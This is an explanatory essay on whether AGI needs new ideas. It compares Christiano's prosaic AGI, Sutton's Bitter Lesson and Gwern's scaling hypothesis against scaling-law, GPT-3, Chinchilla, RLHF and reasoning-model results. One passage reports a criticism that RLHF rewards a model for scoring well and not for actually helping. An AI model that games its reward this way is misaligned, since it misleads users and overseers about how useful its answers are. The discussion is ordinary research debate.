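# Prosaic AGI, the Bitter Lesson and the scaling hypothesis: has AI needed fundamentally new ideas?

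## Three claims that are often treated as one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Researchers have long disagreed about what building it would take. Some think AGI must wait for a discovery about how thinking works, because nobody understands intelligence well enough yet. Others think the main methods already exist and need only be developed and run on far more computing power. Three texts are often cited as statements of the second view: Paul Christiano's 2016 blog post on what he called "prosaic" AGI, Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), and Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020).

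The three writers make different claims based on different evidence, and a discovery that disproved one claim might well not affect the other two. People who cite them often treat them as versions of a single idea. Even Branwen, who usually signs as Gwern, at one point writes "Bitter Lesson/scaling hypothesis", as though the two were the same.

### How a network learns

Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a program's behaviour comes from data instead of rules written by a programmer. Cold Takes' *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"* gives the example of linear regression, in which a model predicts y from x by the formula y = ax + b. The numbers a and b are the model's parameters, and each choice of values, such as a = 24.578 and b = 3.87, gives a different candidate model. The task is to find the values with the smallest squared error, which is the square of the gap between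 the predicted and actual y. For a straight line, a computer can calculate the best values directly.

A neural network is a much larger formula, made up of many simple units, each of which combines numbers from other units and passes on a result. Its parameters set how strongly each unit influences the next, and there may be billions of them. No direct calculation gives the best values here, so training adjusts them in small steps, a procedure called gradient descent. The computer measures the error, usually called the loss, on some examples, works out which slight change to each parameter would reduce it, makes all the changes at once, and repeats. Compute is the amount of calculation this takes, and it grows with the size of the network and the number of examples.

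Pretraining applies the procedure to text. The network predicts the next piece of a passage drawn from a very large collection, and gradient descent adjusts the parameters according to how wrong the prediction was. Nobody has to label the data, because the text itself contains the right answer. Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no examples to copy. The system tries something and receives a score, called the reward, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. A program can learn a board game this way by playing against itself, with winning as the reward.

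### Known methods, enlarged

Christiano is a computer scientist who works on AI alignment, the problem of building AI that tries to do what people want it to do. In the post, dated 19 November 2016, he called an AGI prosaic if building it revealed no fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence and turned up no "unknown unknowns". In his rough design, a large neural network might reproduce "fast" human cognition, roughly the judgements people make immediately, without deliberate steps. Engineers would join it to simple mechanisms such as short-term memory, long-term memory and attention, which lets a network give more weight to the parts of its input that matter at a given moment. They would then train the whole system with some variant of RL. Christiano gave much the same recipe two years later in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing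 real solutions*. He proposed defining an objective and a very broad class of models with attention and internal workspaces, then searching that class for a model that scores well.

This definition leaves a lot of room for research. Christiano expected the builders of a prosaic AGI to learn which particular approach works and to fill in many details of design and training, including model architectures, optimisation strategies and auxiliary objectives. But he thought they might not need a qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. A long series of engineering improvements between 2016 and the first AGI would therefore be consistent with his view, while a new principle of thought on which everything else depended would count against it.

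Christiano put the probability of prosaic AGI at "more than 10%". He saw no convincing argument against the possibility, and he thought the previous thirty years had shown that learning algorithms with plenty of data and computation do surprisingly well against approaches that require an understanding of how to think. He also suggested that someone in 1990 who had to describe a concrete way an AGI might work could reasonably have assigned a 10–20% probability to the same family of methods. If prosaic AGI was possible, he saw a significant chance of broadly human-level AI within ten to twenty years, between 2026 and 2036.

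Christiano did not forecast that AGI would be prosaic, and he did not need to, because his post was choosing a target for alignment research. Nobody in 2016 knew how to align a prosaic AGI, and he thought that building one would not by itself teach people much about how to do it. Researchers could also start at once, because such a system was already concrete enough to think about. If AGI needed something more, it would probably still use many of the same techniques. A 10% chance that AGI would be prosaic is ample for this argument. In the 80,000 Hours interview he called prosaic AI "a motivating goal for research" and set aside the question of whether it was likely.

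This affects how much credit the post deserves. If AGI arrives with no new principle behind it, a person who said "more than 10%" did better than one who said 1%, and worse than one who said 60%. Others have drawn a bolder claim from the post, that AGI *needs* no fundamentally new idea about intelligence and that known methods will be enough if people develop them and scale them up. This no-new-insights claim goes well beyond what Christiano committed himself to in 2016.

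In the 2018 interview, Christiano argued for something close to it. Evolution produced human intelligence by trying random genomes, keeping the ones that did best and varying them a little, and machine learning can run the same kind of search. His naive estimate was that researchers would certainly get general intelligence if they scaled up the experiments of the day by about 20 orders of magnitude (a factor of 10^20). He pointed out that computing had already covered more than that in its history. One objection is that evolution had the whole natural world to work with. He replied that most of the complexity that shaped human minds came from other organisms, and that a simulation that evolves many agents together would produce it automatically.

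This seems fairly strong as an argument about what is possible in principle, but it makes the no-new-insights claim almost empty, because a search with unlimited compute needs no ideas. The dispute is over what known methods can do with the compute people can afford. Christiano was clear about this, and he worried about abilities that unfold over long periods, such as curiosity or play. Testing whether one version of curiosity improves learning might take many simulated lifetimes, and a search that repeats this test for every candidate may need too much compute. For abilities like these, he said, "You have to actually understand them." If one of them turns out to be essential to AGI, and nobody finds a way to train it with less compute, then AGI will require a new insight.

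### Knowledge that people build in

Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, wrote the short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (13 March 2019) about a dispute in AI research over whether programmers should put what they know about a subject into their programs. His argument starts from the falling price of computation. Researchers tend to work as if their compute were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge is the only way to improve a program. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, vastly more compute becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that cannot.

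He makes four observations about this history. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems. This always helps in the short term and pleases the researcher. In the long run, the approach plateaus and even holds back further progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach that scales computation by search and learning. Search here means examining very many possibilities, such as the moves and replies that could follow from a chess position.

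Sutton's first case is chess. The program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years on programs that exploited the game's special structure. Go followed the same course some twenty years later, though learning mattered there as well. Programs played against themselves to learn a value function, an estimate of how good a position is. In speech recognition, the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored a competition in the 1970s. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, a statistical method that needed much more computation, and the statistical entrants won. Deep learning, which means training large neural networks, later used even more computation and less built-in knowledge. Early computer vision methods looked for edges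 or simple solid shapes, and Sutton notes that modern networks no longer use these methods.

His second lesson from these cases is that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should stop looking for simple ways to represent space, objects or other agents and instead build in "only the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity."

Sutton opposes one kind of idea, the kind that builds human understanding of a subject into the machine. Contrary to the common reading, he does not say that AI already has all the methods it needs, and his own examples count against that claim. Someone had to invent hidden Markov models and the learning of value functions by self-play. Even the vision networks he praises keep some structure that people chose, namely convolution (applying the same small detector at every place in an image) and certain invariances. He writes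 that massive computation became available for speech recognition "and a means was found to put it to good use," and that means was a new method. A researcher who takes the essay to heart might well conclude that the field should look harder for better general methods. Sutton, who is among the critics of today's language models, can say so without contradicting the essay.

The four case histories in "The Bitter Lesson" are only suggestive evidence, because Sutton chose them himself and was writing in hindsight. His claim is about "the long run" and gives no date, so a defender can answer any counterexample by saying that not enough time has passed. He also concedes that using human knowledge and using computation need not conflict, and says only that they tend to in practice. That makes the lesson a rule of thumb about where research effort is most productive, and the essay never mentions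 AGI.

### One architecture or many parts

Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written in response to GPT-3, the very large language model OpenAI announced in May 2020, makes a much bolder claim. The strong scaling hypothesis is that once researchers have a scalable architecture, one they can apply fairly uniformly to many kinds of problem, they "can simply train ever larger NNs" (neural networks), and ever more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. Gwern gives self-attention and convolution as examples of such architectures.

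Gwern thinks size has this effect because, given enough parameters and varied enough data, training generally leads a network to replace memorised shortcuts with procedures that work on new cases. For example, a network trained on text containing sums can do quite well at first by storing the answers to the most common ones, and for a few thousand sums this is easier than representing addition. But internet-scale text contains far too many sums to store, and the simplest way to predict them all is to learn addition.

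The argument can be put in numbers. If a model gives probability *p* to the character that actually comes next, its loss on that character is −log₂ *p* bits. A model that guesses evenly among the 256 possible values of a byte has a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning how often letters and spaces occur brings this down to about 5, and learning words and punctuation to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits the sentences begin to make sense. People reach roughly 0.7 on the same task. Closing that remaining gap, small as it looks, would take most of what anyone would call intelligence. Gwern's example is a sentence about a woman named Janelle, who ate ice cream "because she likes sweet things". A model that has no grasp of pronouns and picks "he" or "she" at random loses only one bit in a sentence of more than seventy characters, or less than 0.02 bits per character. Remembering ten sentences later that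 somebody is dead reduces the average loss by even less. A model that closed the whole gap would have to get all such things right, so, according to the argument, training only to lower the loss would eventually produce reasoning.

Gwern admits that the argument supports only the conclusion that a model with a low enough loss would have to be intelligent. It doesn't show that a network anyone can afford will ever reach such a loss. Training might require more text than exists. A network might keep learning surface facts indefinitely, or abstraction might require a different architecture. Gwern had long been unable to refute the argument but was convinced only by the results.

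The essay also describes a rival view, the weak scaling hypothesis, that AGI will need both a great deal of compute and the right algorithms, which researchers must find and tune piece by piece. Gwern's example in 2020 was DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. On Gwern's account, its researchers meant to reproduce something like a mammal's brain module by module, and valued compute largely because it would help them find the right algorithms. This is an outsider's reading, and not a generous one. OpenAI, by contrast, was betting on simple RL algorithms on top of large, simple networks. Gwern quotes Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, on the years when few people believed in neural networks: "The ideas were all there". In Sutskever's view, the field had lacked data, compute and conviction. But he was talking about the rise of deep learning, and his remark doesn't establish that the ideas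 for AGI were all there too.

The distinction between the strong and weak versions tends to get lost in retelling. When the researcher Rohin Shah summarised the essay for the Alignment Newsletter in 2021, he restated the strong version and called it simply "the scaling hypothesis". Without the adjective, a reader can easily take every success of a large network as evidence for the strong version, even though believers in the weak version also expected large networks to succeed. Evidence that separates the two has to show what happens when only size increases.

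### How the claims bear on one another

| Claim | Content | What would refute it | Does it imply the other two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-new-insights claim (drawn from Christiano's 2016 post) | AGI needs no fundamentally new idea about intelligence; known methods, developed and enlarged, are enough | Known methods stall, and AGI comes only after someone discovers a new principle | No. The known methods could include hand-built knowledge, and AGI could need several of them together |
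| The bitter lesson (Sutton) | In the long run, general methods that use more compute beat methods with built-in human knowledge | Important fields in which hand-built knowledge keeps its lead however much compute grows | No. The general method that wins may be one that nobody has invented yet |
| Strong scaling hypothesis (Gwern) | Given one scalable architecture, ever larger networks produce ever more sophisticated behaviour | Larger networks with ample data stop gaining abilities until researchers add a different kind of component | In part. It implies the no-new-insights claim if the architecture already exists, and it favours the bitter lesson as regards learning |

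The case that causes the most confusion is an AGI that is prosaic even though the strong scaling hypothesis is false. Suppose that a network trained only to predict text never learns to carry out a plan that takes several weeks, however large it gets, and that engineers then succeed by adding a long-term memory, a search through possible plans like the search chess programs used in 1997, and RL on long tasks. Researchers had all of these in 2016, and Christiano's sketch included memory and RL from the start. The strong hypothesis would be false, because size was not enough, and the weak one would be roughly right. The AGI would still be prosaic, because the engineers combined known parts without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence.

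Gwern imagined something like this in 2020. A network a hundred times larger than GPT-3 would be trained on text, video and robot data, with some supervised learning added. It would serve as the backbone of an agent that learns and plans like MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, and practises on thousands of tasks such as coding. An editor's note that appeared beside the passage in October 2025 reads "Roughly, yes." So even the best-known statement of the strong hypothesis describes a future system that combines several methods. A defender could answer that each of those parts is itself a network trained at scale and that their abilities come mainly from their size, and the definition is too loose to settle the point.

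The strong hypothesis could also be true while the no-new-insights claim is false, though this is less obvious. The hypothesis begins "once we find a scalable architecture", and finding one might take a new idea. The Transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, dates from 2017, a year after Christiano's post. Gwern thinks its advantage is mostly efficiency and that the older recurrent networks, which read text one piece at a time, would probably have worked with more compute. If he is right, the methods of 2016 were sufficient, though less efficient. If he is wrong, the no-new-insights claim depends largely on whether the Transformer was a new idea about intelligence or a better arrangement of attention, which was already on Christiano's list.

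That question has no agreed answer, and this is where the no-new-insights claim is vaguest. The claim needs a date, because every method becomes a known method soon after somebody invents it, and without a date the claim can never fail. The natural date is that of the post, November 2016. The claim also needs a line between a detail and a fundamental idea, which Christiano did not draw, beyond giving examples of what he counted as detail. One workable test is whether a well-informed researcher in 2016 would have recognised a later method as a variant of something already under discussion. The algorithms that believers in the weak scaling hypothesis expected to find could pass or fail this test. The strong hypothesis is easier to test, because anyone with enough compute can train a larger network and measure whether its loss falls.

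## What the scaling laws and GPT-3 showed

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI ran that test a few months before GPT-3 appeared. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), they trained Transformers of many sizes to predict text and fitted formulas to their losses. The smallest network had 768 parameters and the largest 1.5 billion, not counting those that turn text into numbers. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Training sets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The researchers also varied the networks' depth and width, and how much text a network could process at once.

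### Three power laws

The loss followed a power law in each of three quantities: parameters, data and compute. For a model with N parameters and ample data, the law is

L = (N₀ / N)^0.076

where N₀ is a constant fitted to the results. Under a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor always changes the loss by the same proportion. Going from one million parameters to two million cuts the loss by about 5%, and so does going from one billion to two billion.

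| Quantity increased | Exponent | Effect of doubling it | Effect of a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | loss falls 5% | loss falls 16% |
| Data | 0.095 | loss falls 6% | loss falls 20% |
| Compute, spent as well as possible | 0.050 | loss falls 3% | loss falls 11% |

Each law holds only while the other quantities are not in short supply. If either the network's size or the amount of text is fixed, increasing the other helps less and less. The loss on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, fell in parallel with the loss on the Reddit pages, so the networks were not just learning the quirks of one source.

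The shape of the network hardly mattered. With the same number of parameters, a network of 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. This finding covers only variations on the Transformer, though people have it in mind when they say that architecture is unimportant. Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older recurrent design, which predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as Transformers of the same size but did worse on the later ones. That counts a little against Gwern's view that recurrent networks, given more compute, would have worked too.

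Kaplan and colleagues had no theory of why the laws hold, and they said that without one it was hard to know when to trust the laws. The laws also contradict each other if extended far enough. By their estimates, extra compute is best used mostly to enlarge the model, with little extra text, so the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows for that amount of text. They estimated that the two predictions cross at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a loss of about 1.7, though the compute figure could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. (A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for one day.) At least one of the laws had to fail by that point.

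### What GPT-3 added

GPT-3 took the curve much further. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained eight models, from 125 million parameters to the 175 billion of GPT-3 itself, each on 300 billion tokens. The power law in compute continued for another two orders of magnitude with only small deviations. The fitted curve, as quoted in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, is

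L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

with C in petaflop/s-days and L in nats per token. A nat is the unit of loss that goes with natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.

Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute (C), for which the formula L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048) gives a loss (L) of about 1.73. A model with this loss is on average as uncertain about the next token as someone choosing among five or six equally likely options. With a thousand times as much compute, the formula gives a loss of 1.24, equivalent to between three and four options. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 10%, and halving the loss takes nearly two million times as much compute (2^(1/0.048)).

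The returns are dependable but very expensive, so both optimists and pessimists can cite them. The figure of 1.24 is also less reliable than the arithmetic suggests. GPT-3's training compute was already within a factor of three of the point where Kaplan and colleagues expected their scaling laws to conflict, and a model trained with a thousand times more compute would be far beyond it.

The more surprising finding in the GPT-3 paper was that the models could do some new tasks without further training. Earlier language models usually had to be trained on thousands of examples of each new task. Brown and colleagues instead put solved examples, typically 10 to 100, before a new question and let the model continue the text, a method they called few-shot learning. The model's parameters did not change, so it could use the examples only while processing that text.

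On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, accuracy rose smoothly with model size and reached 71.2%, the best result any system had achieved without looking things up and better than some that did. Arithmetic improved less smoothly. The model with 13 billion parameters got two-digit additions and subtractions right only about half the time, and every other kind of arithmetic problem less than 10% of the time. GPT-3 scored 100% on two-digit addition, 80.2% on three-digit addition and about 25% on four-digit addition. Memorization can't explain much of this, because a search of the training text found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions on the test. Many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, a mistake typical of someone who is actually adding.

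GPT-3 scored 49.4% on WiC, a test of judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. That is no better than chance, and rewording the question several ways did not help. Brown and colleagues suspected that a model that reads strictly from left to right is badly suited to comparing two pieces of text. If so, the problem lies in the model's design, and making the model larger might not fix it.

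The GPT-3 paper also said that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits" and that something else would probably have to supplement it. It suggested learning goals from people, reinforcement learning, and adding images. The paper that gave the best evidence for the strong scaling hypothesis therefore also expressed doubt about it, at least as applied to text prediction alone. One of its authors was Sutskever, whom Gwern counts among the real believers in scaling.

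### The correction of 2022

The 2020 laws were wrong about how to divide additional compute between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that developers with ten times as much compute should train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice for two years, building ever larger models while the training text stayed at around 300 billion tokens.

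Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind to check the advice. They estimated the best split between model size and data in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time. Second, they fixed the compute and varied the size to find which size gave the lowest loss. Third, they fitted a single formula to all the results. With all three methods, they found that size and data should grow at about the same rate, so ten times more compute should go towards a model roughly three times larger, trained on roughly three times more text.

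The earlier error came partly from how the training steps were scheduled. Gradient descent works best when its steps shrink during training and finish shrinking as training ends. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run and measured losses partway through, when the steps were still too large. Short runs on little text therefore had higher losses than they would have had with a schedule of the right length. This made small compute budgets seem to need more text than they did, so the estimated need for text grew too slowly as budgets rose.

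The formula from the third method, for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, is

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited training data. Gopher, DeepMind's largest model at the time, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25, or 1.99. Most of the avoidable loss came from training on too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues then used the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94.

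Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test, even though that gain looks tiny. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher, which was four times as large, scored 60.0%. GPT-3 had scored 43.9%.

The first term, 1.69, is a floor that the loss can't go below, however much compute is used. It represents the part of text that nobody could predict however much they knew, because writers have real choices about what to put next. GPT-3's formula has no floor, so its predicted loss falls towards zero as compute grows. That can't be right, as Kaplan and colleagues had pointed out about their own laws. The 1.69 isn't directly comparable with the 1.24 worked out above, because the two teams used different text and cut it into tokens differently. Its exact value is also uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of the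 data and disputed the confidence intervals that Hoffmann and colleagues had reported. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw the best model size depart from a power law at their largest compute budgets, which they left for later work.

More compute still lowered the loss, so the correction doesn't refute the strong scaling hypothesis. But it shows that clean curves can be misleading about what to scale, and it strengthens one of Gwern's own doubts from 2020, that the method might need more text than exists. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with a trillion parameters should be trained on about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters on over 200 trillion. In May 2022, Gwern reported in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the curves had still not bent, and predicted from the Chinchilla result that parameter counts would stop growing for ordinary Transformers.

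Developers no longer treat the Chinchilla ratio, about 20 tokens per parameter, as a target for every model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as optimal only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use of a model may prefer to train a smaller one on far more tokens per parameter, because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

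The work of 2020 and 2022 can't settle whether the same laws still hold for the largest models of 2026. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to models of up to 16 billion parameters and had only two comparable runs at large scale, Chinchilla and Gopher. The abilities of the newest models are also weak evidence, because they depend a good deal on RL and on compute used while answering. The models could therefore keep improving even if the curve for pretraining had flattened.

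### From loss to ability

These laws all predict loss, and Gwern's argument from text prediction connects loss to intelligence. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the LessWrong writer nost (2021) divided the reasoning into four steps: loss will keep falling as compute and data grow; it may fall all the way to its floor; a model at that floor would have a large share of all human abilities; and falling loss makes models more capable quickly enough to matter.

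nost accepted the first three and rejected the fourth, and this seems to be where the argument is weakest. Suppose that the abilities people mean by "AGI" depend on the last sliver of loss above the floor, a difference too small to measure. Then the first three steps would be true and no affordable amount of scaling would produce AGI.

Gwern's reply rests on the observation that GPT-3 was much more capable than GPT-2 and had a measurably lower loss. Gwern put GPT-2's loss at about 3.3 and wrote that GPT-3 had halved it to 1.73, but this mixes up units. The 3.3 is in bits, calculated as the base-2 logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity (the number of equally likely options), which was about 10. The 1.73 is in nats. GPT-2's loss in nats is about 2.30, so the loss fell by about a quarter. Even that is rough, because the two figures come from different test sets.

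The corrected figure helps Gwern's argument. If cutting the loss by a quarter brought everything that separates GPT-3 from GPT-2, then a given reduction in loss brought more improvement than Gwern thought. The next thousandfold increase in compute would cut the loss from 1.73 to 1.24, a fall of 28%, which is slightly larger than the last one. But this assumes that equal falls bring equal gains, and nobody had shown that.

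nost also doubted that GPT-3 was as large an advance as it appeared. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, GPT-3 with 32 examples per task averaged 71.8, and BERT-Large, a model about 500 times smaller, averaged 69.0 after training on the tasks themselves. Either GPT-3 could do far more than few-shot tests revealed, or a great deal of extra size had bought very little. A better few-shot score may also mean only that a larger model is better at guessing which task the examples are meant to illustrate. nost expected future models to remain weak at abstract reasoning, a forecast that has aged badly, and published the piece as an unfinished draft while no longer agreeing with all of it. The failed forecast does not by itself rescue the fourth step, though, because the models that reason well are not products of text prediction alone.

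Nobody could have predicted GPT-3's particular abilities from the loss curve. As the loss fell smoothly, performance on quiz questions improved steadily, arithmetic improved suddenly, and performance on WiC was no better than chance. Kaplan and colleagues had warned that smooth improvement in the loss might conceal "seemingly qualitative changes in capability". In an imagined interview, Gwern was asked whether anyone had predicted quantitatively that this would happen where it did. He answered "Not that I know of", and gave the same answer about what the next models would learn.

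The third step is also open to question. The loss measures how well a model predicts what a writer will put next, and writers are often wrong. As nost observed, much of the task is therefore predicting and reproducing the mistakes a particular writer is likely to make. A model at the loss floor might contain much more knowledge than its output shows. Getting it to use that knowledge, or to pursue a goal over many steps instead of continuing a passage, is a further problem that the scaling laws don't address.

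## Whether the advances since GPT-3 were new ideas

GPT-3 continued whatever text it received. It had no particular tendency to do what a user asked, and it answered hard questions without working them out first. Between 2020 and 2026, developers went a long way towards fixing both faults by training models on people's judgements of their answers, applying RL to problems with checkable solutions, using more compute on each answer, and connecting the models to other software. The Transformer also needs to be considered, because it appeared in June 2017, seven months after Christiano's post. The no-new-insights claim is compatible with these advances if each would have looked familiar to a well-informed researcher in November 2016.

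### The Transformer

In a Transformer every token is a list of numbers, and attention lets each token take in information from the others. From each token's list the network calculates three more, called the query, the key and the value. If *q* is one token's query and *k* is another's key, the score between them is

s = (q · k) / √d

where *d* is the number of entries in each list. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the first token receives the average of the values under those weights. In Gwern's sentence about Janelle and the ice cream, a trained network can give "Janelle" most of the weight when it processes "she".

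Attention predates the Transformer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio added it to a recurrent translation network in 2014, and Cheng, Dong and Lapata used it within a single text in January 2016. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) kept attention but removed the recurrence. The resulting Transformer can therefore process all the words of a training passage at once, which suits graphics chips. After three and a half days of training on eight such chips, the team's larger model beat every earlier system at translating English into German.

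Christiano counted attention as an ingredient and model architectures as details, so on his terms the Transformer is a detail, though one with an enormous effect.

### Human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's preferences for tasks where no program can calculate a score. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied it to GPT-3 in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022) and called the result InstructGPT. They first trained the model on good answers that people had written. Then people ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second network, the reward model, learned to give the preferred answers higher scores. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the language model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour.

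People preferred the full-size InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters, more than a hundred times smaller than GPT-3. Training the largest version on human feedback took 60 petaflop/s-days, under 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3. So a small amount of the right training improved instruction-following more than a hundredfold increase in size did. This counts against the strong scaling hypothesis, at least if the hypothesis is about size alone. A defender can reply that the feedback mostly brought out abilities that pretraining had already produced.

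Knox and Stone had trained simple agents on people's approval in 2008. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (June 2017), which Christiano led, combined this idea with deep learning, and a simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 human comparisons of short clips. In the 2016 post he had written that nobody had a way to use RL to carry out human wishes rather than optimise an easily calculated reward, and within a year he had partly filled that gap. But the gap was in alignment, and his definition of prosaic AGI concerns ideas about how intelligence works. RLHF is a method for telling a system what people want, so it does not obviously count as a new idea in his sense. He does not think the gap has closed, either. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that he and the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called RLHF a "temporary band-aid, not a cure", because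 it rewards a model for scoring well and not for actually helping.

### Reasoning, tools and agents

OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and kept most of the method secret. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025). The model makes several attempts at each problem, and a program marks each final answer right (1) or wrong (0). An attempt's score is its mark minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if its score is positive or less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the score.

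DeepSeek applied this method alone to a pretrained model and raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised accuracy to 86.7%. As training went on, the model wrote longer solutions and began to recheck its own steps, though the reward depended only on the final answer and the format.

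The parts were old. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in March 2016, partly through RL. *Neural Symbolic Machines* (Liang et al., October 2016), released less than three weeks before Christiano's post, described a network that wrote short programs to answer questions from a database and earned a reward when the answer was right. Researchers lacked a model good enough to start from. If all 16 attempts fail, every attempt gets zero and RL has nothing to reinforce. Pretraining at scale produced a model that sometimes succeeds.

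Still, this advance has the best claim to being a new idea about intelligence. Few people in 2016 expected ordinary written language to serve as the working memory for general reasoning. Ling and colleagues trained a network to write out the steps of algebra problems in 2017, but the practice became common only after GPT-3. A sympathetic reader can call the written steps a form of the short-term memory in Christiano's sketch. That seems fair, but no one would have known from the sketch to build it this way.

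Longer reasoning also takes more inference compute, the compute used when a model answers. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared an ordinary Anthropic model with a reasoning model that probably derives from it. RL improved the answers somewhat at the same reasoning length, but most of the gain came from the model's new ability to use reasoning about 30 times longer. Chess programs already used more calculation for harder decisions in 1997, and in early 2016 Alex Graves published a recurrent network that learned how many steps to take on each input.

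Tools and agents are the easiest advances to classify. A language model writes a command, such as a web search or a piece of code. An ordinary program runs the command and adds the output to the text, which the model reads before continuing. An agent repeats this loop until it finishes a task. OpenAI's WebGPT searched the web this way in 2021, but Liang's 2016 network already wrote programs for an interpreter to run. A researcher in 2016 would have understood every part of the loop, though the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus sees the reliance on tools as a win for a rival approach.

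| Advance | Already known in November 2016 | What came later | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Attention in translation (2014) and within one text (2016) | Attention without recurrence (2017) | Detail, with a very large effect |
| Human feedback | Agents trained on people's approval (2008) | Deep RL from comparisons (2017); InstructGPT (2022) | New for alignment, hardly an idea about intelligence |
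| RL on checkable answers | RL in Go; reward for programs that give right answers | Long written reasoning (o1, DeepSeek-R1) | Known method, result hard to foresee |
| Inference compute | Search in chess; networks with variable thinking time | Thousands of tokens of reasoning per answer | Detail |
| Tools and agents | A network that writes programs for an interpreter | Web search, coding, long tasks | Detail |

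### Does "prosaic" only mean "familiar"?

The table's classifications depend on when they are made. Every large developer now uses RLHF and nobody considers it exotic, so people who speak of "prosaic" AI in 2026 generally include it. But if "prosaic" means "made with current techniques", any AGI will qualify when it is built, because the techniques used to build it will be current by then.

Fixing the baseline at November 2016 removes that problem but not hindsight. The literature of 2016 was large, and almost any later invention resembles something in it. Liang's paper looks prophetic now because reasoning models worked, but a great many papers from the same year led nowhere. An earlier attempt at something similar is therefore weak evidence that a later advance needed no new ideas.

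Christiano's sketch is a better test because he committed to it in advance. He was largely right about attention, memory and a large central network, but less so about training. He expected training to rely mainly on a variant of RL, with imitation learning as one possible ingredient, whereas the breadth of today's models comes mostly from imitating text. Imitation was already a known method, so the claim that no new insights were needed still holds, but a laboratory that had followed the sketch closely in 2016 might have spent years on the wrong part.

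### Dividing the credit between ideas and compute

Some researchers have tried to measure how much of the progress came from better algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) starts from an estimate by Ho and colleagues, who studied hundreds of language models. They estimated that ten years of better algorithms had the same effect as increasing training compute by more than four orders of magnitude, while actual compute grew by seven. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms therefore account for a little over a third of the combined gain.

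The 2025 study found that this division is misleading. Improvements that help equally at every scale account for only a minor share of the gain. The rest help more as compute grows, and the biggest of them was the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. New methods therefore improved the small models of 2023 much less than the large ones. This also weakens Gwern's view that recurrent networks would have reached the same results with more compute, because the extra compute they need grows with scale.

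The usual model of progress is C = A × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) acknowledges that this model is wrong and considers an extreme alternative, in which capability is in effect the smaller of A and T. Better algorithms then do nothing until there is enough compute to use them. If that is close to the truth, the question of what share of the progress came from ideas has no good answer. None of these studies measures how deep an idea is either, and a new training schedule might save a lot of compute without teaching anyone anything about intelligence.

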